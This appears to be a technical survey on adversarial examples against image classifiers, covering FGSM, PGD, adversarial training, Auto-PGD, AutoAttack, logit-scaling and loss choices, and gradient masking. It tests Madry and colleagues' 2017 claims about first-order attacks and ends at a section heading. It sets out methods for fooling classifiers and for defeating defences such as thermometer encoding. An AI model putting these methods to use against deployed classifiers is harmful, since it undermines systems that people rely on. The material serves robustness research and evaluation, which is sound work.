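# Robustness to First-Order Adversaries and the Role of Model Capacity in Fitting Adversarial Examples

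## Adversarial examples, gradient attacks and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In a typical case from Mądry and Kolter's tutorial slides, *Adversarial Robustness*, a neural network classifies a photograph as a pig with 91% confidence, then as an airliner with 99% confidence after a change too faint for a viewer to notice. One of the main defences is adversarial training, in which the network learns from such altered inputs. Much of the work on this defence builds on *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2018), first circulated in 2017. Researchers have argued ever since about two of its claims, which concern the attacks a defender has to worry about and how large a robust network has to be.

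### Small changes and the limits on them

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the name "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, where they searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network mislabel it. They found such a change for every image they tried, on every network. On MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits with brightness from 0 to 1, a typical change of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet about half of them still got the right label. The damage therefore depends far more on the direction of the change than on its size, and random testing is a poor way to find the harmful directions. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a system fails one time in a billion,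 a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

A claim of robustness has to come with a threat model, which states what the attacker may do. Carlini and colleagues divide the threat model into the attacker's goal (any wrong label, or a particular one), knowledge of the network, and capabilities. In most of this literature, the attacker may add any change δ of size at most ε to an input x.

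The size of a perturbation usually means one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Shifting all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ size of 0.1 and an ℓ2 size of 2.8, while turning a single pixel from black to white gives a size of 1 in both. A value such as ε = 0.1 therefore means little without the norm and the pixel scale. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, authors often write ε = 8 for brightness values from 0 to 255, which is about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1.

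Real attackers have no reason to respect either norm, and Carlini and colleagues call this kind of threat model "highly limited". They still defend using it, arguing that it is precise enough to test and that a network that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic threats. Robustness under this model does not show that a network is robust to those threats.

### The min-max problem

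Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters θ (its weights) to make a loss L(θ, x, y) small on average over pairs of an input x and its correct label y. The loss grows as the network puts less probability on the correct label. Nothing in this objective concerns the near neighbours of x. Madry and colleagues took the robust version from the older field of robust optimisation. It replaces the loss at x with the highest loss anywhere in the allowed set:

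minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The part in brackets is the inner maximisation, which finds the allowed change to one input that raises the loss most while the network is held fixed. The attacker solves this problem, and the trainer solves the outer minimisation over θ. The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* explains that the order matters because the attacker moves second and can tailor the attack to the parameters the trainer chose.

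An attack can raise the loss substantially without causing an error. The prediction stays correct as long as the correct label has more than half of the probability. If that probability falls below half, whether the prediction stays correct depends on how the rest is spread over the other labels.

### One gradient step

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL, is a list with one number per pixel, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel brightens. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed to treat the loss as if it were linear across the whole allowed set and to jump straight to the point where that approximation is highest:

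x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) reduces each entry of the gradient to its sign, +1 or −1. Under an ℓ∞ limit, each pixel can change by up to ε regardless of the others, so moving every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss maximizes a linear loss. A pixel with a tiny gradient therefore moves as far as one with a huge gradient.

For example, a linear classifier might label an input positive when its score, 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃, is above zero. The input (0.2, 0.3, 0.4), whose true label is positive, has a score of 0.3. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε = 0.1, the score can fall by at most 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35. One FGSM step produces this maximum fall by lowering the first and third coordinates and raising the second, which gives (0.1, 0.4, 0.3), a score of −0.05 and the wrong label. A second step could not lower the score further within the limit,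 since the gradient has the same signs everywhere. For any linear score with weights w, the largest fall is ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. FGSM is therefore also exact for logistic regression, which turns a linear score into a probability. Under an ℓ2 limit of 0.1, the worst change is proportional to the weights themselves instead of their signs, and the score falls by only about 0.23, so this input is still classified correctly.

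The effect is small with three coordinates, but with n coordinates and an average absolute weight of m, the linear model's score falls by εmn. The fall therefore grows with the number of pixels, while the change to each pixel stays at ε. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s on MNIST with 1.6% error, and FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised the error to 99%.

FGSM is no longer exact for a network with several layers. Most modern image networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and set negative ones to zero. This makes the network piecewise linear, and the gradient at x describes only the piece that contains x. An FGSM step usually leaves that piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the straight line from an image to its FGSM example tends to cross more pieces than a line in a random direction. Over long distances, a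 single gradient is thus a less reliable guide to the network's behavior in the attack's direction than in a random one.

### Many gradient steps

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes small steps and computes the gradient again after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) ]

The method is called projected gradient descent, although the attacker increases the loss. α is the step size, normally smaller than ε, and Π is the projection, which moves a point outside the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. In ℓ∞, the projection clips any pixel that has changed by more than ε so that it differs from its original value by exactly ε. In ℓ2, the attacker steps along the gradient scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks any δ longer than ε to length ε. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) used the same clipped update starting from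 x, while Madry and colleagues start from a random point in the allowed set. FGSM is the special case of one step from x with α = ε.

A hypothetical one-pixel example shows why PGD uses small steps, projection and random starts. Suppose ε = 0.1 and δ is the change in the pixel's brightness. As the pixel brightens, the loss rises at a rate of 1 until δ = 0.03, then falls at the same rate. As the pixel darkens, the loss falls until δ = −0.02, then rises at the same rate up to the edge at −0.1. The slope at x is positive, so FGSM moves to +0.1, where the loss is 0.04 lower than at x. PGD with α = 0.01 climbs to the peak near 0.03, for a gain of 0.03. The true maximum is a gain of 0.06 at −0.1, which PGD cannot reach from x. It does reach it from any start below −0.02, and projection then keeps it at the edge. A uniformly random start falls in that region 40% of the time, so five independent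 runs all miss the maximum about 8% of the time. This is why testers restart PGD several times and keep the result with the highest loss. The step size must also suit the number of steps, because a run with steps that are too small ends before it can cross the set, while steps that are too large skip over peaks as FGSM did.

Real networks show a similar gap between one step and many. Kurakin and colleagues attacked a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The network labelled 78% of unaltered images correctly. At ε = 16 on the 0–255 scale, one step towards the class to which the network gave the lowest probability reduced its accuracy to 29.5%, and repeated small steps towards that class reduced it to 0.7%. A network that they had trained on one-step examples scored 73.9% against the one-step attack and 1.5% against the repeated one, so accuracy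 against the weaker attack was almost no guide to accuracy against the stronger. In their lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (2018), Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues advise against using FGSM for either attack or defence.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the trainer attacks the current network on each batch of training data, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to θ at the attacked inputs, and updates θ. Each update changes the network slightly, so the attack has to start over for the next batch. With seven PGD steps per input, each update takes roughly eight times as much computation as in ordinary training.

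The random start also helps prevent the network from learning to stall the attack while adversarial examples remain. If every attack began exactly at the training points, the network could learn a loss that is nearly flat at those points and steep just beside them. *From adversarial examples to training robust models* gives this as the reason for randomising.

Even training on FGSM examples brought some benefit. It reduced the error of Goodfellow and colleagues' network on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, while control runs with random noise of the same ℓ∞ size still had errors of 86.2% and 90.4%. In the tutorial chapter, a small network trained on MNIST against PGD at ε = 0.1 has an error of 2.8% under PGD, compared with 71% for the same design trained only on unaltered data. In its taxonomy of attacks, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) counts adversarial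 training among three classes of defence that have proven resilient. The other two are randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most likely answer, and formal verification.

PGD is used both to test trained networks and to generate examples for training new ones. A PGD attack that works well for testing may work poorly for training, and vice versa.

### What the attacker can observe

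Attacks, like optimisation methods, can be classified by the information they use. A zero-order attack uses only the network's outputs, either the scores for every class (which NIST calls a score-based attack) or just the winning label (a decision-based attack). A first-order attack, such as FGSM or PGD, also uses gradients of a loss with respect to the input. Second-order information describes curvature, which is how the gradient changes as the input changes. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 colour values, the gradient has 3,072 entries, and one backward pass through the network computes all of them. The full matrix of second derivatives has over nine million entries.

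A first-order attacker has all the information that a zero-order attacker has, plus gradients. But PGD is only one way to use gradients, and a zero-order search may beat it where the gradients are misleading.

Security researchers also classify attackers by their access to the network. A white-box attacker knows the whole network, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what queries return. White-box attackers are not limited to first-order methods. If the network is small enough, they can use the weights to write it as a system of constraints and solve it exactly, which they could not do with gradients alone. Robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box attackers under the same limit on δ, but not the reverse.

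In a transferred attack, a black-box method, the attacker makes adversarial examples against a substitute network and uses them on the target without needing the target's gradients. In early work, Szegedy and colleagues found that examples made for one small MNIST network caused a 20.3% error rate in another, while larger random noise caused no errors. Because a transferred attack uses the substitute's gradients, its failure is only weak evidence that a direct attack would fail.

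### Why attacks and proofs give opposite bounds

The inner maximisation is usually too hard to solve exactly for a network of useful size, so testers approximate it from below or above. Each adversarial example that an attack finds proves that the network fails on that input, but one may still exist when the attack finds none. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified correctly after an attack, is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and a better attack may lower it. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) labels its own results as upper bounds for this reason.

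A proof works from the other side. A verifier may show that no allowed change to an input can alter its label, often by replacing the network with a simpler relaxation whose worst case is at least as bad. When such a proof fails, the input may be vulnerable, or the relaxation may just be too loose. The share of inputs with a successful proof, the verified accuracy, is a lower bound. Suppose that an attack breaks 400 of 1,000 test images and a verifier certifies 450 others. The true robust accuracy then lies between 45% and 60%, and the remaining 150 images are undecided. (Authors who speak of the loss instead of the accuracy swap the words, since an attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss.)

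We can prove by arithmetic that the three-weight score above cannot fall by more than 0.35, and FGSM lowers it by exactly that amount. For deep networks, the gap between the proven limit and the drop an attack achieves can be wide.

### Capacity, fitting and generalising

A network's capacity is the complexity of the functions it can represent. Researchers measure it by width (units or filters per layer), depth (number of layers) or number of parameters. Kurakin and colleagues use "capacity" to mean the number of parameters. These measures don't always grow in proportion to one another. Doubling the width of two adjacent fully connected layers quadruples the number of weights between them, while doubling the network's depth roughly doubles the total number of parameters.

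We can expect capacity to matter for robustness because some models cannot represent the functions it requires. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that a linear model cannot stay constant around each training point and still give different outputs at different points. A network with one hidden layer can approximate such a function arbitrarily well, given enough units, but training may not find the right weights. A larger network may make training more likely to find such a function, even where a smaller one could represent it.

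Fitting means doing well on the training data, and generalising means doing well on new data from the same source. Robust fitting means correctly classifying every training point and every allowed perturbation of it. A network could do this and still have adversarial examples around most new images. Slides by Mądry and Kolter plot accuracy on training data and on new data over the course of training. The two stay close in standard training, but a large gap opens between them in adversarial training. A larger network that reaches a lower adversarial loss on its training set has therefore fitted better, but only testing it on new data can show whether it is also more robust there.

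### The two claims of 2017

Madry and colleagues presented their paper at a workshop on principled approaches to deep learning at the 2017 International Conference on Machine Learning, and published it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2018. They conjectured, with support from experiments, that PGD reaches about as high a loss as any first-order attack can, so a network robust to PGD is robust to all first-order attacks. They also claimed that fitting adversarial examples takes more capacity than fitting ordinary ones, because the boundary between classes has to go around a whole box of allowed changes at each data point instead of the point alone.

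## Gradient attacks that beat standard PGD

People have drawn three claims from Madry and colleagues' conjecture about PGD. The search claim is that PGD finds about the highest loss that any first-order attack can find on a fixed network. The training claim is that a network trained on PGD examples resists all first-order attacks. The test claim is that any network that survives a PGD test, however it was trained, is robust to all first-order attacks. Attacks that use only gradients have since beaten PGD many times. These attacks refute the test claim, though PGD-trained networks have lost only a few points of accuracy to them.

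### One name for many attacks

PGD requires the tester to choose the step size, the number of steps, the number of random restarts and the loss to maximize. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) compares some of these choices on 43 published networks, always with 100 steps and five restarts. On Madry and colleagues' PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε gave robust accuracies of 44.93%, 44.83% and 46.46%. The smallest step gave 67.38% and the largest 57.31% on a network from Zhang and Wang (2019), but 44.45% and 48.83% on one from Shafahi and colleagues (2019). A tester who fixes one step size in advance will therefore overestimate the robustness of some networks without knowing which.

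Running PGD for more steps does little to strengthen the attack. When Croce and Hein ran it for 1,000 steps, the loss levelled off early at every step size except the very smallest, which gave no better results in the end. The number of steps in a published test is therefore a poor measure of how hard the test was.

Restarting PGD many times can make it a stronger attack. Madry's group released a PGD-trained MNIST network as a public challenge, and Liu and Tsang (2020), in *Towards Sharper First-Order Adversary with Quantized Gradients*, attacked it with 200-step PGD at ε = 0.3. The strongest of five separate runs reduced accuracy to 92.56%. With fifty restarts, counting an image as misclassified if any restart succeeded, accuracy fell to 89.49%.

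Liu and Tsang also changed how the attack uses the gradient. They divided the gradient by its largest absolute entry, multiplied it by a constant such as 100 or 200, and rounded each entry to a nonzero integer, rather than keeping only its sign. Pixels with larger gradients therefore take larger steps. This change alone lowered the single-run figure from 92.56% to 92.17%. Combining it with an attack that moves a whole batch of images jointly lowered the figure to 90.07% in a single run and 88.32% with 100 restarts. The lead over PGD shrank from about 2.5 points in single runs to just over one point with many restarts, so part of the single-run advantage comes from using a small budget more efficiently. Liu and Tsang summarize the 2017 result as showing that a PGD-trained network is "robust to any first-order attack". Their attack shows that this is not strictly true, though with many restarts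 it beats PGD by only about a point on this network.

### How the cross-entropy gradient vanishes

The choice of loss can make a far larger difference. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, its logit zᵢ, and turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The usual loss for both training and attack is the cross-entropy, −log p_y, where y is the correct class. Its gradient with respect to the input is

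∇ₓCE = (p_y − 1) ∇ₓz_y + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ ∇ₓzᵢ

The first term pushes the correct logit down, and the others push the wrong logits up, each in proportion to its probability. When the network is very confident, p_y is close to 1 and every other pᵢ is close to 0, so all the coefficients are tiny. In exact arithmetic this would be harmless, because PGD under an ℓ∞ limit uses only the sign of each gradient entry, not its size. But most networks run in single precision, a 32-bit number format whose smallest positive value is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵.

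Suppose a three-class network gives an image the logits 120, 10 and 0, and the first class is correct. The other two classes have probabilities of about e⁻¹¹⁰ (1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸) and e⁻¹²⁰. Single precision rounds both to zero and p_y to exactly 1. Every coefficient in the formula is then zero, and so is the gradient. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD stays where it started and the tester records the image as robust.

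Dividing all three logits by 10 gives 12, 1 and 0. This keeps the order of the classes the same for every image, so the rescaled network makes the same decisions and has the same adversarial examples. The runner-up's probability is now about e⁻¹¹, or 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, which single precision represents easily, so the gradient is no longer zero and PGD can move.

Rounding affects the gradient well before the gap reaches 110. From a gap of about 17, p_y rounds to exactly 1 while the wrong classes keep small positive probabilities. The gradient then loses its first term, so the attack pushes the wrong logits up without pushing the correct one down.

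Croce and Hein applied this rescaling to a CIFAR-10 network from Atzmon and colleagues (2019). With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and 100 steps of PGD had almost no effect. Dividing the logits by a constant made the same attack effective. This is a simple case of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the network's gradients do not lead to them.

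A fixed divisor suits some images and not others, so Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, multiply the logits by a new factor c at every step. They choose c to maximize c(1 − p_y), the main coefficient in the gradient. Too large a c makes 1 − p_y shrink exponentially, while too small a c shrinks the gradient directly. With two classes, the best c brings the gap between the logits to about 1.28, whatever it was before.

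This rescaling cut the accuracy of Atzmon and colleagues' network under 100-step PGD from 79.12% to 40.12%. On 14 other CIFAR-10 networks under an ℓ∞ limit, it cut accuracy by 0.6 to 3.2 points. Rounding may not fully explain those smaller gains, because rescaling also changes how the gradient weights the wrong classes against each other. Rescaling also doesn't fix every failure. One of the 14 networks kept 47.05% accuracy under the rescaled attack but only 39.76% under a stronger combination of attacks, and rescaling made no difference on a PGD-trained MNIST network.

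### Losses made from logit differences

Another remedy is to avoid exponentials altogether. Carlini and Wagner's margin loss (2017) is the highest wrong logit minus the correct logit:

margin = max_{i≠y} zᵢ − z_y

It is positive exactly when the network makes an error, so it measures what the attacker wants. In the example above it equals −110, and its gradient is the gradient of the runner-up's logit minus that of the correct one, with no vanishing coefficient. It does still depend on scale, and Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling of the logits could in principle mask its gradient too. They therefore divide by another difference of logits:

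DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ) / (z_{π1} − z_{π3})

DLR stands for difference-of-logits ratio, and z_{π1} and z_{π3} are the largest and third-largest logits. Adding a constant to all the logits changes neither difference, and multiplying them by a positive constant scales both equally, so the ratio stays the same. For example, logits of 120, 10 and 0 give −110/120, or about −0.92, as do logits of 12, 1 and 0. The value lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified image and turns positive only when the model misclassifies the image.

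All of these losses leave open which wrong class the attack will move towards. At each step, the margin loss follows whichever wrong class has the highest logit at that moment, and this may lead to a dead end while a class further down the list was within reach. A targeted attack picks one wrong class t and works towards it from start to finish, then tries the next. Croce and Hein's targeted version of their loss is

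targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_{π1} − (z_{π3} + z_{π4})/2)

The new denominator keeps the loss from becoming constant. With the old one, the ratio would be exactly −1 whenever the correct class ranked first and the target third, so the attack would have no gradient to follow.

The targeted attack, run against nine classes in turn, gave a lower robust accuracy than five restarts of the untargeted version in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with a hundred classes) and ImageNet. Compared with the untargeted version, it lowered the robust accuracy of Madry and colleagues' network by a further 1.75 percentage points and that of Zhang and Wang's by a further 11.67. However, the untargeted version was stronger on six of nine MNIST networks.

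Cross-entropy has another weakness, which exact arithmetic would not fix. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) shows that the point with the highest cross-entropy may not be an adversarial example, even when one exists. Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can reach only two points. At point A, the correct class has probability 0.11, one wrong class has 0.09 and the other eight have 0.10 each. The loss is −log 0.11, or about 2.2, but the predicted label is still correct. At point B, the correct class has 0.49 and one wrong class has 0.51. The loss is only about 0.7, but the predicted label is wrong. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses A and misses the adversarial example at B. So even if the search claim were exactly true for cross-entropy, PGD might still miss adversarial examples that another first-order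 attack could find.

Robey and colleagues' attack, BETA (for "best targeted attack"), uses gradient ascent to maximise the margin z_j − z_y separately for each wrong class j, then returns the perturbation with the largest margin. They call this bilevel because it links two optimisation problems with different objectives, with the attacker maximising the margin and the trainer minimising cross-entropy. They prove that if the largest margin over all wrong classes and allowed perturbations is positive, the perturbation that achieves it produces an adversarial example, and that otherwise none exists. The proof assumes an exact maximum for every class, which gradient steps do not guarantee.

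In the BETA paper's tests on a PGD-trained network for CIFAR-10, 40-step PGD left 45.91% accuracy and 10-step BETA left 43.64%. However, BETA took ten steps towards each of nine classes, so it used 90 gradient steps to PGD's 40. On the same network at the end of training, PGD was the stronger attack, leaving 39.45% accuracy against BETA's 40.21%. BETA is most useful as a simple attack that comes close to the best ones. On nine leading networks, 30-step BETA left accuracy only 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher than AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks.

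### Cycles and adaptive steps

PGD with a fixed step size can also get stuck in a loop. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) found that this happens often when the attack fails. After the starting point is chosen, plain PGD is deterministic, and each point depends only on the previous one. If it ever returns to an earlier point, it will repeat the same steps forever.

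PGD can get stuck in a loop, as an example with two pixels shows. Each pixel can change by at most 8 brightness levels, in steps of 2, and the loss rises steadily towards a peak at the changes (3, 12), outside the allowed square. From (0, 0), PGD moves to (2, 2), (4, 4), (2, 6) and (4, 8). The next step goes to (2, 10), which projection returns to (2, 8), and the one after goes to (4, 10), which projection returns to (4, 8). PGD then keeps alternating between (2, 8) and (4, 8) and never reaches (3, 8), the point with the highest loss in the square. A step of 1 from (4, 8), followed by projection, would reach it.

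Doldo and colleagues traced a PGD run on a CIFAR-10 network in which successive signed gradients settled at a cosine similarity of about 0.7, meaning that about 15% of the entries switched sign at every step while the rest stayed the same. They saw PGD cycle between two points most often on ImageNet, while longer cycles were more common on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. All the cycles ran along the boundary of the allowed set. Their improved PGD stores a short code for each point it visits and stops as soon as a point recurs. It gives exactly the same robust accuracy as the full run with up to 96% fewer steps.

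Auto-PGD, which Croce and Hein designed in 2020, changes the step size as it goes. The tester chooses only the number of steps. Each update first computes an ordinary PGD step u, then mixes it with the previous move:

uₖ₊₁ = Π[ xₖ + ηₖ · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ)) ]

xₖ₊₁ = Π[ xₖ + 0.75 (uₖ₊₁ − xₖ) + 0.25 (xₖ − xₖ₋₁) ]

The last part, called momentum, carries a quarter of the previous move into the next one. The step size η starts at 2ε, wide enough to cross the whole allowed range in one step. The algorithm can halve η at fixed checkpoints, which come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 in a run of 100. It does so if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the step size did not change at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since then. After each halving, the search goes back to the point with the highest loss so far, so the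 run gradually shifts from exploring the allowed set to refining the best point it has found.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of ordinary PGD, using three step sizes, each with and without momentum. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 of the 43 networks with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss, and 35 with the logit ratio. The exceptions were mainly networks with masked gradients, on which very large steps of 2ε worked best because they act somewhat like a random search.

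The averages over all 43 networks show how much each change contributes:

| Robust accuracy, average of 43 networks | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | Logit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed-step PGD | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| Auto-PGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Changing the step rule lowered the average by one or two points, and changing the loss by four or five. Almost two thirds of Auto-PGD's gain from the margin loss came from two networks, Atzmon and colleagues' and one from Pang and colleagues (2020). On Madry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, cross-entropy was the best of the three untargeted losses.

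Doldo and colleagues see less benefit in adaptive steps, reporting that Auto-PGD often does no better than fixed-step PGD. They also report that plain PGD typically comes within a point of the best ensemble of attacks on ImageNet. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) similarly found that Auto-PGD improved on 100-step PGD with the same cross-entropy loss by less than half a point on ImageNet networks. But they found a larger gap between PGD and the ensemble, of 2.0 to 3.6 points on ten of eleven networks and 9.2 on the other. On these networks too, most of the gap comes from the loss and the choice of targets.

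### AutoAttack and the evaluation of 2020

Since different attacks fail on different networks, Croce and Hein combined four of them into AutoAttack, which has no settings for the tester to adjust:

- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, with 100 steps and no restarts.
- Auto-PGD on the targeted logit ratio, with 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes that score highest on the original image.
- FAB, which uses the gradients of the logits to look for the smallest change that crosses the boundary to a chosen class, again for nine classes.
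- Square Attack, a random search that uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Robust accuracy can therefore be lower under the combined attacks than under the strongest single attack, because two attacks with the same success rate may break different images.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers, 43 of them under ℓ∞ limits and six under ℓ2 limits. In all but one case, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had published. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. For the one exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points too high, and the original authors had needed a PGD variant with 180 restarts of 200 steps each to get theirs. First-order attacks were responsible for most of these results: Auto-PGD on the targeted logit ratio beat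 the published figure for 45 of the 49 networks on its own. (Square Attack was the strongest of the four on MNIST.)

Two of the CIFAR-10 networks, tested at almost the same ε, show how differently the attacks can behave:

| CIFAR-10 accuracy | PGD-trained network of Madry and colleagues | Network of Atzmon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Without an attack | 87.14% | 81.30% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 44.75% | 79.67% |
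| Auto-PGD, targeted logit ratio | 44.28% | 41.16% |
| FAB, targeted | 44.75% | 40.73% |
| Square Attack | 53.10% | 47.99% |
| AutoAttack | 44.04% | 40.22% |
| Published figure | 47.04% | 43.17% |

For the PGD-trained network, the three gradient attacks give accuracies within half a point of each other. For Atzmon and colleagues' network, changing the loss from cross-entropy to the targeted logit ratio halves the accuracy. Testing with cross-entropy alone would place their network 35 points above the PGD-trained one, when it is actually about four points below. Atzmon and colleagues did not make this mistake, and their published figure was only three points too high, about the same error as for the PGD-trained network.

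The test claim is therefore false, even for attacks that use only gradients. The most extreme case is the network from Pang and colleagues, which classified 93.52% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy stayed above 85% under 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy and five restarts, at all three step sizes, but Auto-PGD on the targeted logit ratio reduced it to zero.

The training claim holds up much better. The accuracy of Madry and colleagues' network dropped from 47.04% to 44.04%, but plain PGD with 100 steps, five restarts and a step size of ε/4 already lowers it to 44.83%, so new kinds of attack account for only about a quarter of the drop. The fair comparison is between well-run PGD and the best first-order attack, and the difference is also small for other networks trained on PGD examples. On CIFAR-10, a network from Engstrom and colleagues (2019) kept 51.90% accuracy under plain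 PGD with the same settings and 49.32% under targeted Auto-PGD. Their ImageNet network fell from 31.4% to 27.7%. Two networks from Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) fell from 56.82% to 53.43% on CIFAR-10 and from 20.57% to 18.98% on CIFAR-100. The published figure for the CIFAR-100 network was 28.1%, so most of its drop from that figure comes from a weak original test.

PGD-trained networks thus lose between half a point and four points to better first-order attacks. Cross-entropy PGD seems to remain a fairly good attack on networks trained with it, and it fails badly mainly on networks produced by other methods.

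### Attacks on the leading networks since AutoAttack

AutoAttack became the standard test for RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks, so it is the obvious comparison for new attacks. Xie and colleagues define a margin loss using probabilities instead of logits, as the highest probability among the wrong classes minus the probability of the correct class. The gradient of this loss is a weighted mix of two cross-entropy gradients, one away from the correct class and one towards the most probable wrong class. With ordinary PGD, this loss gave lower robust accuracy than the best older loss on every network they tested, by more than a percentage point on most ImageNet networks.

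Their full attack first runs gradient ascent on one of the two terms in this margin, then on the whole margin. Combined with targeted Auto-PGD, it gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on all 29 leading networks they tested, in a quarter of the time. The difference was 0.02 to 0.15 percentage points, which on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images means two to 15 more misclassified images per network.

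Combining more attacks lowers measured robust accuracy very little. Xie and colleagues combined 17 attacks against the ten leading CIFAR-10 networks, and for nine of them the measured accuracy was only 0.07 to 0.18 percentage points below AutoAttack's figure. For the tenth, a classifier that blends the outputs of two networks, it was 0.99 points below. The true robust accuracy may still be lower, but years of work on first-order attacks have barely changed the figures for leading networks.

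*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports a similar result for CIFAR-10 networks trained with a fast form of adversarial training. Over four training runs, accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%, and AutoAttack's FAB and Square components succeeded on no image that Auto-PGD had missed. Accuracy was 50.44% under a separate strong attack that relaxes the limit on the perturbation during the search.

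An attack's budget can matter more than its novelty. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) cuts AutoAttack from 100 steps to 40 and leaves out FAB, and the resulting accuracies are about half a point higher than on the RobustBench leaderboard. That difference is more than three times the largest gain from Xie and colleagues' faster combination. When a paper reports figures "under AutoAttack" with such changes, those figures can be compared with each other but not with the leaderboard.

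Under other threat models, first-order attacks still have more room to improve. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) studies attackers who may change only a few pixels, with a limit of 20 for most of its CIFAR-10 networks. Its new attack uses gradients to suggest changes and the loss to decide which to keep. Across the CIFAR-10 tests, it broke 455 images that a version of AutoAttack for this threat model missed, and it missed 263 that the AutoAttack version broke. On four robust ImageNet networks, the counts were 90 and 60. Each attack misses many images that the other breaks, so a single gradient attack is still an unreliable test of robustness to changes in a few pixels.

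## Networks whose gradients hide adversarial examples

In Atzmon and colleagues' network, rounding reduced the gradient to zero, and using a different loss restored it. Other networks are harder to attack with gradients, either because their designers added a component that degrades the gradient or because training had the same effect. Gradient masking that comes from training matters more for the 2017 claims, because a network could do well against PGD throughout training without becoming robust.

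### Three ways to spoil a gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that follows from the design of a defence. They describe three forms and a way around each.

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, often because the network contains a step with no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces the brightness of each pixel with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and so does nearly every other value between 0.6 and 0.7. A slight change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues run such a network unchanged to get its output, but substitute a smooth approximation of the encoding when they compute the gradient. Each gradient is then slightly wrong, but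 over many steps the attack still finds adversarial examples.

Random gradients arise when a defence draws random numbers for every prediction, for instance to resize the image or switch off some of the network's units. Each gradient describes only one draw, and the next prediction will use another, so the attacker follows the average gradient over many draws.

Vanishing and exploding gradients come from very long computations. Some defences clean the image with an optimisation loop before classifying it. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all the steps in the loop, so a factor of 0.9 at each of 200 steps shrinks the gradient to less than a billionth of its size, while a factor of 1.1 makes it almost 200 million times larger. The attacker can avoid differentiating through the loop by searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged.

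### Nine defences in 2018

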